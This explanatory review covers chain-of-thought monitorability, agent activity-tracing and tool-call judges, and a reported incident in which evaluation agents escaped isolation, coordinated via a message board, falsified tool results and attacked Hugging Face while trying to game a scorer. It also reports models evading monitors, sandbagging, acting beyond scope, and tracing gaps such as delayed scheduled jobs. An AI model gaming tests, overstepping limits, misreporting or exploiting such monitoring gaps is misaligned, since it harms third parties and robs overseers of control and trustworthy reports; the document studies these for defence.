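A model's stated reasoning is weaker evidence if the model can change it without changing its answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested 13 models on this ability, which the company calls controllability. The researchers added instructions about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, to ordinary benchmark problems and counted how often the chain of thought followed the instructions.

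The tested models complied with the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Larger models complied somewhat more often, while longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning made compliance less likely. In one small open-weight model, compliance fell more than tenfold during training. OpenAI found the low compliance reassuring, but said it didn't know why compliance was low or whether it would stay low.

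Controllability rose sharply with Astra. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. In UK AISI's separate test, Sol complied in 48% of samples and Astra in 93%. Astra's controllability also increased during reinforcement learning, the opposite of the earlier pattern. OpenAI is still investigating the cause. It is quite confident that changes in architecture don't explain the increase, and it has found that controllability correlates with the ability to solve problems without written reasoning.

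Following a user's instruction about lowercase letters is different from hiding a goal, and OpenAI describes the test as a proxy. But a low score was a reason to think models couldn't disguise their reasoning even if training gave them a tendency to try, and that reason is much weaker for Astra.

### GPT-6 Astra's reduced monitorability

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, reports that the model's monitorability has decreased and that its chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information. The overview attributes these findings largely to adversarial evaluations, in which OpenAI pushed the model to avoid its monitors. The most alarming results did come from these evaluations, but the system card shows that monitorability also fell in tests without such pressure.

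| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Adversarial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitorability from the chain of thought alone | Higher at most lengths | Lower at most lengths | No |
| Monitorability from actions and outputs alone | Lower | Higher | No |
| Monitorability from reasoning and actions together | Higher at most lengths | Lower at most lengths | No |
| Deliberate wrong answers that a monitor caught from the reasoning, after an instruction to avoid detection | Nearly 100% | Below 11% | Yes |

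In the ordinary tests, most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, some of which were empty or nearly empty. Where Astra wrote more, the difference from Sol mostly disappeared. Based on the argument about hard tasks, we would expect this from a model that can do more without writing.

On a few tests, Astra was harder to monitor even when it wrote at length. In one set of health questions, OpenAI changed the prompt in a way that measurably shifted Astra's answers, but the reason in its chain of thought appeared unrelated to the change. The hint experiment tests for the same fault. On coding tasks designed to be impossible, Sol tended to describe a workaround openly as a way past the limit, while Astra often described it as normal restructuring of the code. OpenAI considers this consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning, which Howe and Carroll found could mislead a small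 monitor, but not proof of deliberate concealment.

The adversarial tests measured what Astra could do when told to, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors. Monitors usually did better when they could see the agent's actions. In one set of sabotage tasks, almost no attempts got past a specialised monitor that saw both reasoning and actions. But actions reveal little about sandbagging, because a deliberately wrong answer can look the same as a mistake. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if it tried to sandbag covertly.

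When a monitor detects less sandbagging, innocent-looking reasoning also becomes weaker evidence that the model is honest. Suppose a model sandbags in one run out of 100 and the monitor never flags an honest run. If the monitor catches 95% of sandbagging, a run that it passes has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being sandbagged. If it catches 11%, the chance is about 1 in 112, close to the 1 in 100 chance before anyone read the reasoning. A written admission would still be strong evidence of sandbagging in both cases.

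OpenAI released Astra partly because other tests suggested that it misbehaves less often than Sol. When OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, its monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. These figures are encouraging, but OpenAI's production monitor reads the chain of thought along with the actions, so a model that writes less incriminating text could receive fewer flags for the same conduct. Astra's reasoning also mentioned that the run might be a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI excluded cases where either model had mentioned this.

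UK AISI found two further problems with the reasoning text. Astra reasons in a compressed style with more unclear phrases, although people can generally follow it. The reasoning summaries that customers receive were also sometimes missing, in up to 80% of cases on long simulated cyber tasks.

### A reason or an excuse?

Even clear reasoning can leave the goal uncertain. UK AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated all the tools, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system. In some runs, Astra attacked simulated open-source projects outside the scope of the exercise. In every run of a subset more likely to produce this behaviour, Astra considered the scope in its reasoning, but it often went beyond the scope anyway. A monitor that treated discussion of the rules as a sign of compliance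 would have been wrong in many of those runs.

Astra also frequently wrote that the environment might be simulated. If that belief led to the attacks, Astra might not attack real targets, and the result would be less worrying. But UK AISI doesn't yet know how much the belief influenced Astra's actions. In earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their scope. Astra's remarks could reflect its actual reason for attacking, or they could be a justification for something it would have done anyway.

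Changing the conditions is a better way to find out what a model is trying to do than rereading its stated reasoning. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. So the gap in the instructions contributed to most of the attacks, whatever Astra wrote about them. UK AISI is running further experiments on how believing the environment is simulated affects the model's behavior.

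OpenAI acknowledges a similar limit. It uses a language model to identify runs in which Astra's thoughts about being graded seem to have affected its behaviour. The system card notes that this judgement doesn't establish causation, because it relies on an interpretation of the chain of thought.

### Evidence from inside the model

A model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, could provide evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. They exist even when the chain of thought is empty. Young cites research on whether activations contain information about an answer's correctness missing from the reasoning, and suggests that this kind of analysis might detect unfaithful text. Only the provider, or someone who hosts an open-weight model, can read the activations.

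Some companies have begun to use them. Anthropic's probes are already part of its defences against misuse. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI is adding activation-based classifiers to its internal monitoring, alongside automated investigators. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the flagged process stops.

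This doesn't yet establish that activations reveal what a deployed agent is trying to do. The monitorability results in the Astra system card all come from monitors that read text. The card lists activation monitoring among the alternatives OpenAI is still investigating, and gives no false-positive or false-negative rates for it. Activation classifiers are also trained on examples, and one trained on staged deception might detect the topic of deception rather than an agent deceiving someone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* adds that the activations at one layer don't represent the whole process behind a prediction.

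OpenAI suggested in 2025 that researchers could also use its monitorability suite to test monitors based on a model's internals. The most informative cases would be runs like those where Astra misbehaved and wrote little or nothing, because a monitor that reads only the chain of thought has almost no evidence in such runs.

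## Can requests, reasoning and executed actions be matched in one record?

When an agent writes little about its plans, investigators have to rely more on what it did. But one program usually logs the model's requests and another logs the machine's events. To join the two logs, someone has to work out which of the model's replies, if any, caused each event.

### How AgentSight links the two streams

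AgentSight, the monitor that recorded the staged theft of a list of user accounts, does this on Linux. It uses eBPF, a feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. Zheng and colleagues describe a process with four steps:

1. **Capture the model traffic.** The harness encrypts its messages to the model. AgentSight attaches probes to the encryption library and copies the text just before encryption or just after decryption, so it needs no proxy and no change to the agent.
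2. **Capture operating-system events.** Other probes record when a process starts, opens a file or connects to another machine. A filter in the kernel keeps only events from the agent's process and its descendants.
3. **Link the events to the replies.** AgentSight uses three signals. Process ancestry connects a program to the agent that started it. Closeness in time connects an event to a reply that arrived shortly before, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds. Argument matching looks for file names, addresses or commands from the reply in the system calls that follow.
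4. **Judge the combined trace.** A second language model, instructed to act as a security analyst, reads the linked events and returns an explanation with a confidence score.

For most customers, the joint record will contain at most a summary of the model's reasoning, because decrypting the connection doesn't expose reasoning that the provider withholds.

### One link that holds and one that breaks

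Suppose the insurance company's upload tool starts a program on the employee's machine. The model's reply names the customer's file and the outside address. A fifth of a second later, a child process of the harness opens that file and connects to that address. All three signals agree, so the link is very probably correct. The second model can then trace the events from the employee's request, through the letter with the planted instruction, to the connection.

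Suppose the letter tells the agent to schedule the upload for that night. The agent writes a script and adds it to the system's scheduled jobs, and AgentSight can link both changes to the model's reply. Hours later, the operating system's scheduler runs the script. The scheduler isn't a descendant of the harness, so the kernel filter discards the event. The delay is also far longer than half a second. The file name and address might still match, but the event never reaches the software that compares them.

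Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, illustrate this failure with a scheduled job that gives an attacker remote control of the machine. They infer the failure from AgentSight's design and leave a side-by-side test of such attacks to future work.

AgentSight could also make a wrong link. If two sub-agents share a harness and open the same customer's file within half a second of each other, both fit on ancestry, time and file name. Argument matching can fail when the command changes on its way to the shell, which Yang and colleagues found sometimes happens.

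### What the AgentSight tests measured

Zheng and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slowed Claude Code on three tasks, running each three times. The slowdown was 3.4% for exploring a software project, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling, an average of 2.9%. The code-writing slowdown was about one second on a 23-second task, so ordinary variation in the model's response time could account for much of it. Bao and colleagues later repeated the comparison on similar tasks with five runs each. The individual figures differed, but the average was again 2.9%.

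The evidence on detection is much weaker. In the injection case, AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37 before the second model identified the attack, but the paper doesn't check each link against a known correct answer. In another case, the second model identified why an agent kept repeating a failed web search. These case studies don't give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

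AgentSight is still in development. By August 2026 it supported several coding agents, but its documentation says it can't trace Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, through eBPF. For Cursor, it relies on session files that the editor saves. This loses the main advantage of eBPF tracing, which is that the agent's own software doesn't write the record.

### Labels instead of time windows

AgentLoupe handles delayed actions by labelling the processes, files and network connections the agent uses. When the harness sends the model a new prompt, AgentLoupe creates an identifier and assigns it as a label to the process responsible. Child processes inherit the label. Any file a labelled process writes also gets the label, as does any process that later opens that file. Network connections carry labels in a similar way.

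In the overnight upload, the script would carry the label of the exchange in which the agent wrote it, and the scheduler would pick up that label whenever it opened the script. In a staged attack of this kind, Bao and colleagues traced the scheduled job's network connection back to the original request. In a second test, the labels connected a session that planted an instruction in a project file to a later session that followed it. Full tracking slowed the three tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%.

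Labels can spread too far. If a process reads one labelled file and then writes a hundred others, all hundred may appear to come from the agent. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label with each independent prompt and storing a reference to the old one. Bao and colleagues acknowledge they haven't measured how often AgentLoupe adds a false link or misses a real one.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) follows files in much the same way, but without reading the model traffic. It is unrelated to Sidik and Rokach's AgentWarden. In the paper's test, an independent program read a marked file tens of seconds after the agent had finished, and the monitor still linked the program to the agent. The monitor reproduced the expected chain in all 120 runs, but these repeated a single prepared scenario. The marks also disappear if the machine restarts or the kernel removes its record of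 the file from memory, so the monitor could still miss an overnight job.

A third approach is to leave a link out when the evidence is ambiguous. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) argues that a false attribution can do more harm than an acknowledged gap, because it can blame one agent for what another did. Its optional matching program looks for processes that fit a requested command, by default within three seconds. If exactly one fits, the program records a link and marks it as inferred, not as proof of cause. If several fit, it records no link.

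Wong and Chen confirmed with artificial event streams that this rule fails when the monitor misses the real process and one lookalike remains. The version of their collector that runs on several operating systems often misses processes because it checks for them at intervals. It caught 18 of 30 very short-lived processes when it checked every 20 milliseconds, and none when it checked every 500 milliseconds. It also increased running times by 62% to 409% on workloads full of file operations and short processes. Those workloads didn't include waiting for a model, so the figures aren't directly comparable with AgentSight's 2.9%.

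None of these systems can follow an action into a remote service. If the upload tool runs on another company's server, the local record ends at the connection to that server.

### Checking the request against the task first

A company that only wants to stop the upload doesn't need to match anything to system events. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) proposes four layers of control: a sandbox, a check on each requested call, restricted permissions between agents, and an append-only log. Ge names the second layer intent verification, where "intent" means the authorised purpose. A language model receives the user's task and one proposed tool call, but not the agent's reasoning, and answers "allow" or "block" with a one-sentence reason.

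In the insurance case, this should be enough to block the upload, as it would be for auto mode's classifier. The judge might even catch the overnight version, because the tool call that writes the script would contain its text. But if the script only downloaded further instructions, the judge would have little evidence.

Ge tested the check on 1,081 artificial tool calls: 504 were harmless, 457 came from prompt injections or poisoned reference material, and 120 came from malicious plugins that did more than they declared. The table gives results for four of the tested set-ups and excludes the plugin calls. The first figure in each pair is for the Chinese samples and the second for their English translations.

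| Judge | Harmful calls blocked | Harmless calls blocked | Median time per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 95.8% / 94.3% | 27.5% / 29.2% | 0.5 s / 0.5 s |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.2% / 98.5% | 9.7% / 20.1% | 0.9 s / 1.2 s |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.0% / 95.4% | 3.2% / 12.3% | 1.0 s / 1.1 s |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with GPT-4o-mini rechecking its blocks | 91.9% / 92.6% | 1.9% / 6.7% | 2.8 s / 3.0 s |

All of these judges blocked more than 90% of harmful calls, so they differ mainly in how much legitimate work they would interrupt. On the malicious plugins, Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o-mini caught between 75% and 94% of the calls, which were harder to judge because each combined the requested operation with a hidden one.

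### How realistic are the samples?

GPT-4o-mini wrote the samples from templates, and Ge checked the labels on 108 of them without a second reviewer. Many of the attacks are probably easier to recognise than real ones. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for a summary of meeting notes and the agent tries to download and run a program from a domain with "evil" in its name. A competent attacker would choose a domain that looked like part of the company's normal business.

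Ge's smaller tests support this suspicion. On 30 samples written by hand to evade the judge, GPT-4o-mini blocked only 50%, and two Qwen models blocked 63%. The hardest to catch were those that falsely claimed authority for the action. When Ge wrote 40 plugin attacks directly in English instead of translating them, detection was 12 to 18 percentage points lower than on the translated set. Both sets are too small to give precise rates, but the results suggest the main figures are optimistic.

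As judges, GPT-4o-mini blocked all 100 cases sampled from InjecAgent, an independent collection of prompt injections, and Qwen3.5-9B blocked 99. But Ge extracted the attacker's tool call from each case and presented it on its own, which may have made it easier to spot. The sample contained no harmless calls, so the test did not measure false alarms.

GPT-4o-mini also judged samples it had written itself, which may have skewed its results. Ge points out that Qwen3.5-9B, from a different company, caught about as many attacks, so familiarity with its own writing probably didn't inflate GPT-4o-mini's detection rate by much. It might still have made GPT-4o-mini less likely to flag its own harmless samples, which would make its false-positive rate look too low.

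Finally, roughly half the samples were attacks, far more than a company would normally see. Ge calculates that if 1% of calls were attacks, 22.7% of GPT-4o-mini's blocks would be correct given its error rates in Chinese, and 7.3% given those in English. Adding the first-stage Qwen model would raise these figures to 32.8% and 12.3%. Ge concludes that the check shouldn't be the only barrier.

### What a usable joint record needs

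To trace an attempted upload back to the letter that caused it, the company needs records it can connect reliably. Inferring the connections afterwards is the least reliable method.

Logs are easier to match if each requested action has an identifier that appears in every log the action reaches. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives an example log entry that connects the session, the agent's plan, the tool call and the permission for that call. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime that records explicit links from the model's call through the tool to the system call, and flags any expected piece that is missing. These links cover only actions that pass through the runtime, so a company would still need kernel monitoring for the rest.

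*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows how an identifier works in an invented case where a company requires a person to approve certain emails. For one email, the authorisation server records the approval at 10:02:11, the agent logs the send at 10:02:14, and the mail gateway logs delivery a second later. The recipient and a digital fingerprint of the attachment match in all three logs. This match is much stronger evidence than close timestamps, because three separate programs recorded the same details.

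The order of events also matters, because an approval recorded after an email has gone out doesn't authorise it. But *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which existing agent logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so a monitor could only flag risky kinds of action. Numbering the entries shows their order within one log. Comparing logs from different machines also requires synchronised clocks, or a shared identifier that makes the exact time less important.

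Sub-agents need their own identifiers because the operating system may not distinguish them. Wong and Chen note that a sub-agent can share a process with its parent, and that two agents can issue commands through the same program. If the insurance company's agent delegated the summary, the harness would have to pass the original task's identifier to the sub-agent and record it with every later call. Otherwise, the record might list the upload under the right process but the wrong agent.

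The agent must not be able to change the record. Ge found that OpenClaw, the open-source harness, kept its log in an ordinary folder where a compromised agent could overwrite it. AgentSight saves recorded sessions in the current folder by default, so an agent working there might be able to delete them unless the operator chooses another location. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log kept away from the agent's machine, in which each entry includes a code computed from the previous one, so changing or removing an entry breaks the chain. Someone with full control of the log could still rewrite the whole chain, and only a copy of the latest code held elsewhere would reveal the change.

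An unaltered log can also be incomplete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) states that its tamper-evident log doesn't guarantee that every event reaches the recorder. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 395 records that agent harnesses had written about their own runs and found that 33 would mislead a reader, in some cases because the harness had dropped tool calls. One harness, SWE-agent, produced 31 of the 33, so this isn't a typical rate. Protecting those records from tampering would only have preserved the mistakes. An investigator can find missing entries only by comparing the log with one that a different program wrote.

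### When the records disagree

The company should decide how to interpret a mismatch before anyone reads the records, as Zhao recommends. Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy: supported, contradicted or undecidable. In the email example, one message has a confirmation from the agent's chat window but no approval in the authorisation server's log. If the log is complete for the hour when that message was sent, the message alone contradicts the claim that a person approved every email under the policy. The log is missing for the hour when another message was sent, so the verdict on that one is undecidable.

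The same approach would work for the customer's file:

| Upload in the model traffic | Connection in the machine's record | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | Present, to the same address | The upload probably started; check how much data left |
| Requested | Absent, with no gaps in monitoring | Something blocked the upload, or it failed before connecting |
| Requested | Absent, but monitoring had a gap | Undecidable without another record |
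| Not requested | Present | Look for a delayed job, an altered command or an unrelated program |

Investigators should also keep the original records after joining them. ExecWeave writes its inferred links to a separate file, so a reader can reject a link without losing the observations behind it. If a joint record stored only the second model's account of events, that model's mistakes would be much harder to find.

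### Reviewing afterwards and blocking in time

AgentSight is suited to reviewing what an agent has already done. It can link a connection to a reply only after the connection exists, and the second model analyses the trace separately while the agent keeps running.

Ge's check can block a call because the call waits for the verdict. In a test of all four layers on 100 samples, the median delay was 0.98 seconds, nearly all of it spent on the language model. Limiting Qwen3.5-9B's answers to ten tokens cut its median time on the Chinese samples from about 2 seconds to 0.3, and it caught almost as many attacks. A delay like this may be acceptable for risky calls, given how long the agent's own model takes to respond.

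A joint record could still help with blocking if its links were ready before the next action. AgentLoupe and Agent-Warden update their labels inside the kernel as events happen, so a kernel-level control could in principle refuse the overnight upload because the script came from a session that had read an outside letter. Cui and colleagues leave this kind of enforcement to future work. Blocking would need more accurate labels than auditing does, because a false link could stop the company's ordinary overnight jobs instead of just wasting an investigator's time.

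## What does governance need to know that a record of actions cannot show?

A complete record of the overnight upload would let the insurance company block the address and tell the customer. But the company might still not know whether the letter, the prompt, the model or an employee caused the upload, so it would have to guess what to fix.

The argument for giving overseers more than a record of actions has four premises:

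1. The same action can have different causes.
2. Those causes call for different remedies, and may make different people responsible.
3. Investigators often can't tell the causes apart from a record of actions.
4. The prompts, the requested tool calls and the model's reasoning can narrow the choice.

If these premises hold, whoever chooses the remedy or assigns responsibility needs access to the extra evidence, which we can call intent-level visibility. This evidence only has to rule out some of the causes, so the argument doesn't assume that a model's stated reasons are what drove it.

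### Five causes of one action

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it listed four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. An overeager agent understands the user's goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve. An agent can also be mistaken about what its action will affect, for example by treating a shared resource as a test copy. A prompt injection can redirect the agent. A misaligned model can pursue its own goal, though Anthropic said it wasn't seeing this in practice at the time. A fifth cause is a user who asks for the harmful action.

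In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching the machine for other access tokens instead of asking for permission. Any of the five causes could explain that search.

| Cause of the search | Evidence that would point to it | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction | A prompt that asks for other people's tokens | Hold the user to account, or restrict the user's access |
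| Overeagerness | Reasoning that treats the search as a way to finish the task | Clearer limits, and training that rewards stopping to ask |
| An honest mistake | Reasoning that takes the tokens to be meant for this task | Better labels and separate credentials |
| A planted instruction | A file or web page that tells agents to collect tokens | Remove the text, look for copies and trace its author |
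| A goal of the model's own | Similar searches in many runs where nothing in the task explains them | Withdraw the model and investigate its training |

The second premise does not always hold, because some remedies work whatever the cause. Keeping unrelated tokens off the machine would have made this search harmless in all five cases. The third premise depends on how much the record of actions includes. The authentication error just before the search suggests overeagerness, but someone could also plant an instruction for agents to follow after such an error.

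### Blocking without a diagnosis

Anthropic lists four causes of harmful actions and says, "In all four cases, the defense is to block the action." A blocked action does no harm, whatever caused it. Anthropic tuned auto mode's classifier for overeagerness and honest mistakes because it had examples of those from internal testing.

The decision to block depends mainly on what the user authorised. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a software project). The agent finds the branches on the shared server that match a pattern and tries to delete them. Whether it misunderstood the request or took it too far, the request is too vague to authorise an irreversible deletion, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The classifier can determine this from the user's message and the command.

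The case for monitoring intent is therefore much stronger for explaining a single action than for preventing it. A wrong explanation can lead to a wrong remedy, and the agent may then try again by a route that no control covers.

### How the attack on Hugging Face came to light

In July 2026, OpenAI was using the ExploitGym evaluation to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents that should have worked in isolation found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

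OpenAI asked outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to help check what the agents had done (OpenAI, 2026). It also turned to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, which worked with Redwood Research on a separate assessment of the agents' behaviour.

Records of actions were enough to expose the attack. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its agents were involved. According to its August technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. On 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company.

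OpenAI alerted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and had found one of OpenAI's server names in its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned from this exchange that it was responsible.

OpenAI had received earlier alerts. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using a shared software server as a message board. On-call staff nevertheless advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the server. OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*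 (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

These alerts came from security and system monitoring, although OpenAI also had the agents' full reasoning. The reasoning became important later, when investigators tried to explain the attack.

| Record | What it revealed | What it left uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's own systems | The intrusion, its timing and a trace of OpenAI's server | Who was responsible, until the companies compared evidence |
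| OpenAI's security alerts | Network scanning, the takeover of a server and later unusual activity | The link to Hugging Face, and the agents' purpose |
| The agents' message board | How they shared discoveries and divided up the work | Messages sent elsewhere, and reasons that agents didn't post |
| Transcripts with full reasoning | What the agents expected of the scorer, and whether they recognised the attack as out of scope | Missing or falsified passages, and whether the stated reasons drove the attack |
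| Records of training runs | Earlier cheating and unauthorised communication | How much each part of the training contributed |

### Why the agents attacked

METR's team, which had about 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files, reached different conclusions from Fortune (2026) about what the agents wanted and whether they considered their actions cheating. Fortune had reported in late July that the agents were looking for answers to their tasks in Hugging Face's datasets, which was the obvious explanation, and that they might not have considered this cheating.

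To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent had to submit a flag, a piece of data meant to prove that it had broken into the target program. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so they could have passed by submitting the flag.

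Although the agents already had what they needed to pass, they put most of their joint effort into finding a way around the scorer. They went on to attack another company, Hugging Face, which some of them hoped would hold clues about how the scorer worked. An investigator with only a list of their operations would find this baffling. The agents were acting on a false belief, and what they wrote shows that they held it.

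METR also tried to count the agents' motives. It had GPT-5.6 Sol agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when joining peaked, and tag every reason those agents gave. Of the 100, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%.

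METR didn't have time to check these tags closely. The categories also overlap, since an agent might want the record of an earlier attempt to learn how the scorer had judged it. METR's conclusion is more convincing because the agents already had the flags and many were confident that their tasks were impossible, so a stolen answer would have been of limited use. OpenAI, which had the same transcripts, still describes the agents as looking for solutions. METR and OpenAI agree that the agents were trying to cheat on a test, but even with access to the agents' reasoning, they disagree about exactly what the agents wanted from Hugging Face.

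Some of this evidence was available without access to the agents' reasoning. The agents posted their messages through tool calls, so a tool-level log with complete arguments would have contained them. Anyone who read those messages could have learned that the agents were trying to deceive the scorer.

The reasoning was more useful for showing what the agents understood about their permissions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR looked for such remarks in a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often recognised the behaviour as unintended. One agent called the activity malicious and decided to stay out of it. Many of the others are unlikely to have made an honest mistake about what was permitted.

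### Finding a cause that leads to a remedy

The attack doesn't fit neatly under any one of Anthropic's four causes. The agents were persistent, as overeager agents are, but an overeager agent is trying to help the user, and these agents knew they were cheating. Messages from other agents worked a little like planted instructions, and 25 of the 100 agents joined at least partly because another agent gave them the job. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which looks like a goal outside the assignment. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this.

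OpenAI looked for the origin of the behaviour in training by reviewing the reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of past runs. It found that these forms of cheating had increased over the training runs behind the models involved. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which reinforced the behaviour. This finding suggests a change to training, whereas logs of the intrusion would mainly have led OpenAI to fix its network.

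Yet one of the most useful clues came from test results. Of the evaluation's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI could use these figures to identify tasks to repair or remove without knowing what any agent had been thinking.

Even full transcripts may not explain why a model tends to cheat. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. In this case, METR couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it, and the behaviour's origin in training was outside the agreed scope. METR could therefore say much more about what the agents were trying to do than about how they came to behave this way.

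The records of actions weren't fully reliable either. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which agents had falsified the results of tool calls. The examples it noticed were small, obvious tests, and it couldn't rule out subtler ones. In one example, the agent noted in its reasoning that the false output had appeared as planned. The agents showed no similar interest in altering their reasoning.

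OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. But METR found the false results in transcripts OpenAI had supplied, so the two accounts conflict unless they refer to different logs.

### Refused attempts as evidence

A record of outcomes leaves out an agent's failed or blocked attempts because they do no direct harm, but these attempts can be early evidence of what the agent will try.

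On 8 May, during training, an OpenAI agent had a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open. It tried to get onto the internet by attacking the shared software server, and failed. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded. The failed attempt came two months before the attack on Hugging Face and was a sign that an agent with an impossible task might attack the systems around it. OpenAI now acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

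A tool-level log like the one in Microsoft's toolkit can preserve much of this evidence. Refused attempts therefore strengthen the case for recording what agents request, but not necessarily for reading their reasoning.

A rise in blocked attempts may only reflect more use. If a company's controls block attempts in 30 of 10,000 runs one month and in 90 of 30,000 the next, the count has tripled but the rate is still 0.3%.

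The rate can also rise without any change in the model. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board when they were allowed more reasoning, and that use could also rise with task difficulty. A company that starts giving its agents longer and harder tasks should therefore expect more attempts per run. To tell whether the model has changed, it would need to compare similar tasks with similar limits, and count the runs with at least one attempt instead of the total attempts, because one persistent agent could make dozens.

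Some refusals aren't evidence of a tendency, because the control has blocked a harmless call. An attacker who sends the company a batch of documents with planted instructions could also raise the number of refusals. Prompts and reasoning can help investigators distinguish a change in the model from a change in the material it receives. A falling count can also be misleading if agents have found a route that the control doesn't cover.

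### The case for governing by outcomes

The opposing view is that governance should limit what agents may do and hold someone liable for the harm they cause, without considering intent. Ayres and Balkin (2024) make the legal case in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. Many laws depend on a person's state of mind. In US law, for example, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ayres and Balkin argue that current AI programs don't have intentions in the way humans do, so a law that requires intention might let people escape liability by using a program.

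The law can already deal with this kind of problem in two ways. It can treat an actor as having intended the foreseeable consequences of an action, or it can compare the conduct with a standard such as reasonable care, whatever the actor was thinking. Ayres and Balkin would apply both to AI and place liability on the people and companies that design, supply or use the program. Depending on the area of law, they might have to show reasonable care, meet the higher standard expected of a trustee, or accept strict liability, which means paying for the harm even if they were careful. Using a program in place of a human employee shouldn't reduce anyone's duty of care.

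They also explain why the law considers people's mental states. A strict rule against false statements might frighten people out of saying true and valuable things, so the law tolerates some harm to protect their freedom. Programs have no such freedom to protect, and the threat of a lawsuit doesn't frighten them, so the usual reason for investigating intent despite the difficulty doesn't apply to them.

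Under strict liability, a customer in the insurance case whose file had leaked could claim compensation from the company without proving whether the letter, the prompt or the model caused the agent to send it. The company would then have a financial reason to find the cause itself, without a regulator reading its transcripts. Ayres and Balkin mention a 2023 US bill that applies a similar idea to securities law. It would replace the requirement to prove intent with strict liability, unless the person took reasonable steps to prevent the violation.

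Rules about permissions are also easier to audit. An auditor can test whether an agent can send a customer's file to an outside address, but has no equally direct way to test whether the agent's stated reasons are sincere. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI ran its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky tool calls, on some of the agents' past runs. In these preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. This suggests that existing checks on actions could have interrupted the attack before anyone understood the agents' motives, although OpenAI was testing its own product after the event and the agents had no chance to adapt to it.

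Evidence about intent can also make a harmful act look better than it was. One agent in the Hugging Face attack used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The AI agent METR used to analyse the transcript didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR ordered a second review, another analysis agent suggested the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change and the owner might have too. METR found that its analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. A reviewer who looked only at the change, the stolen credentials and the false description would have had less reason to excuse it.

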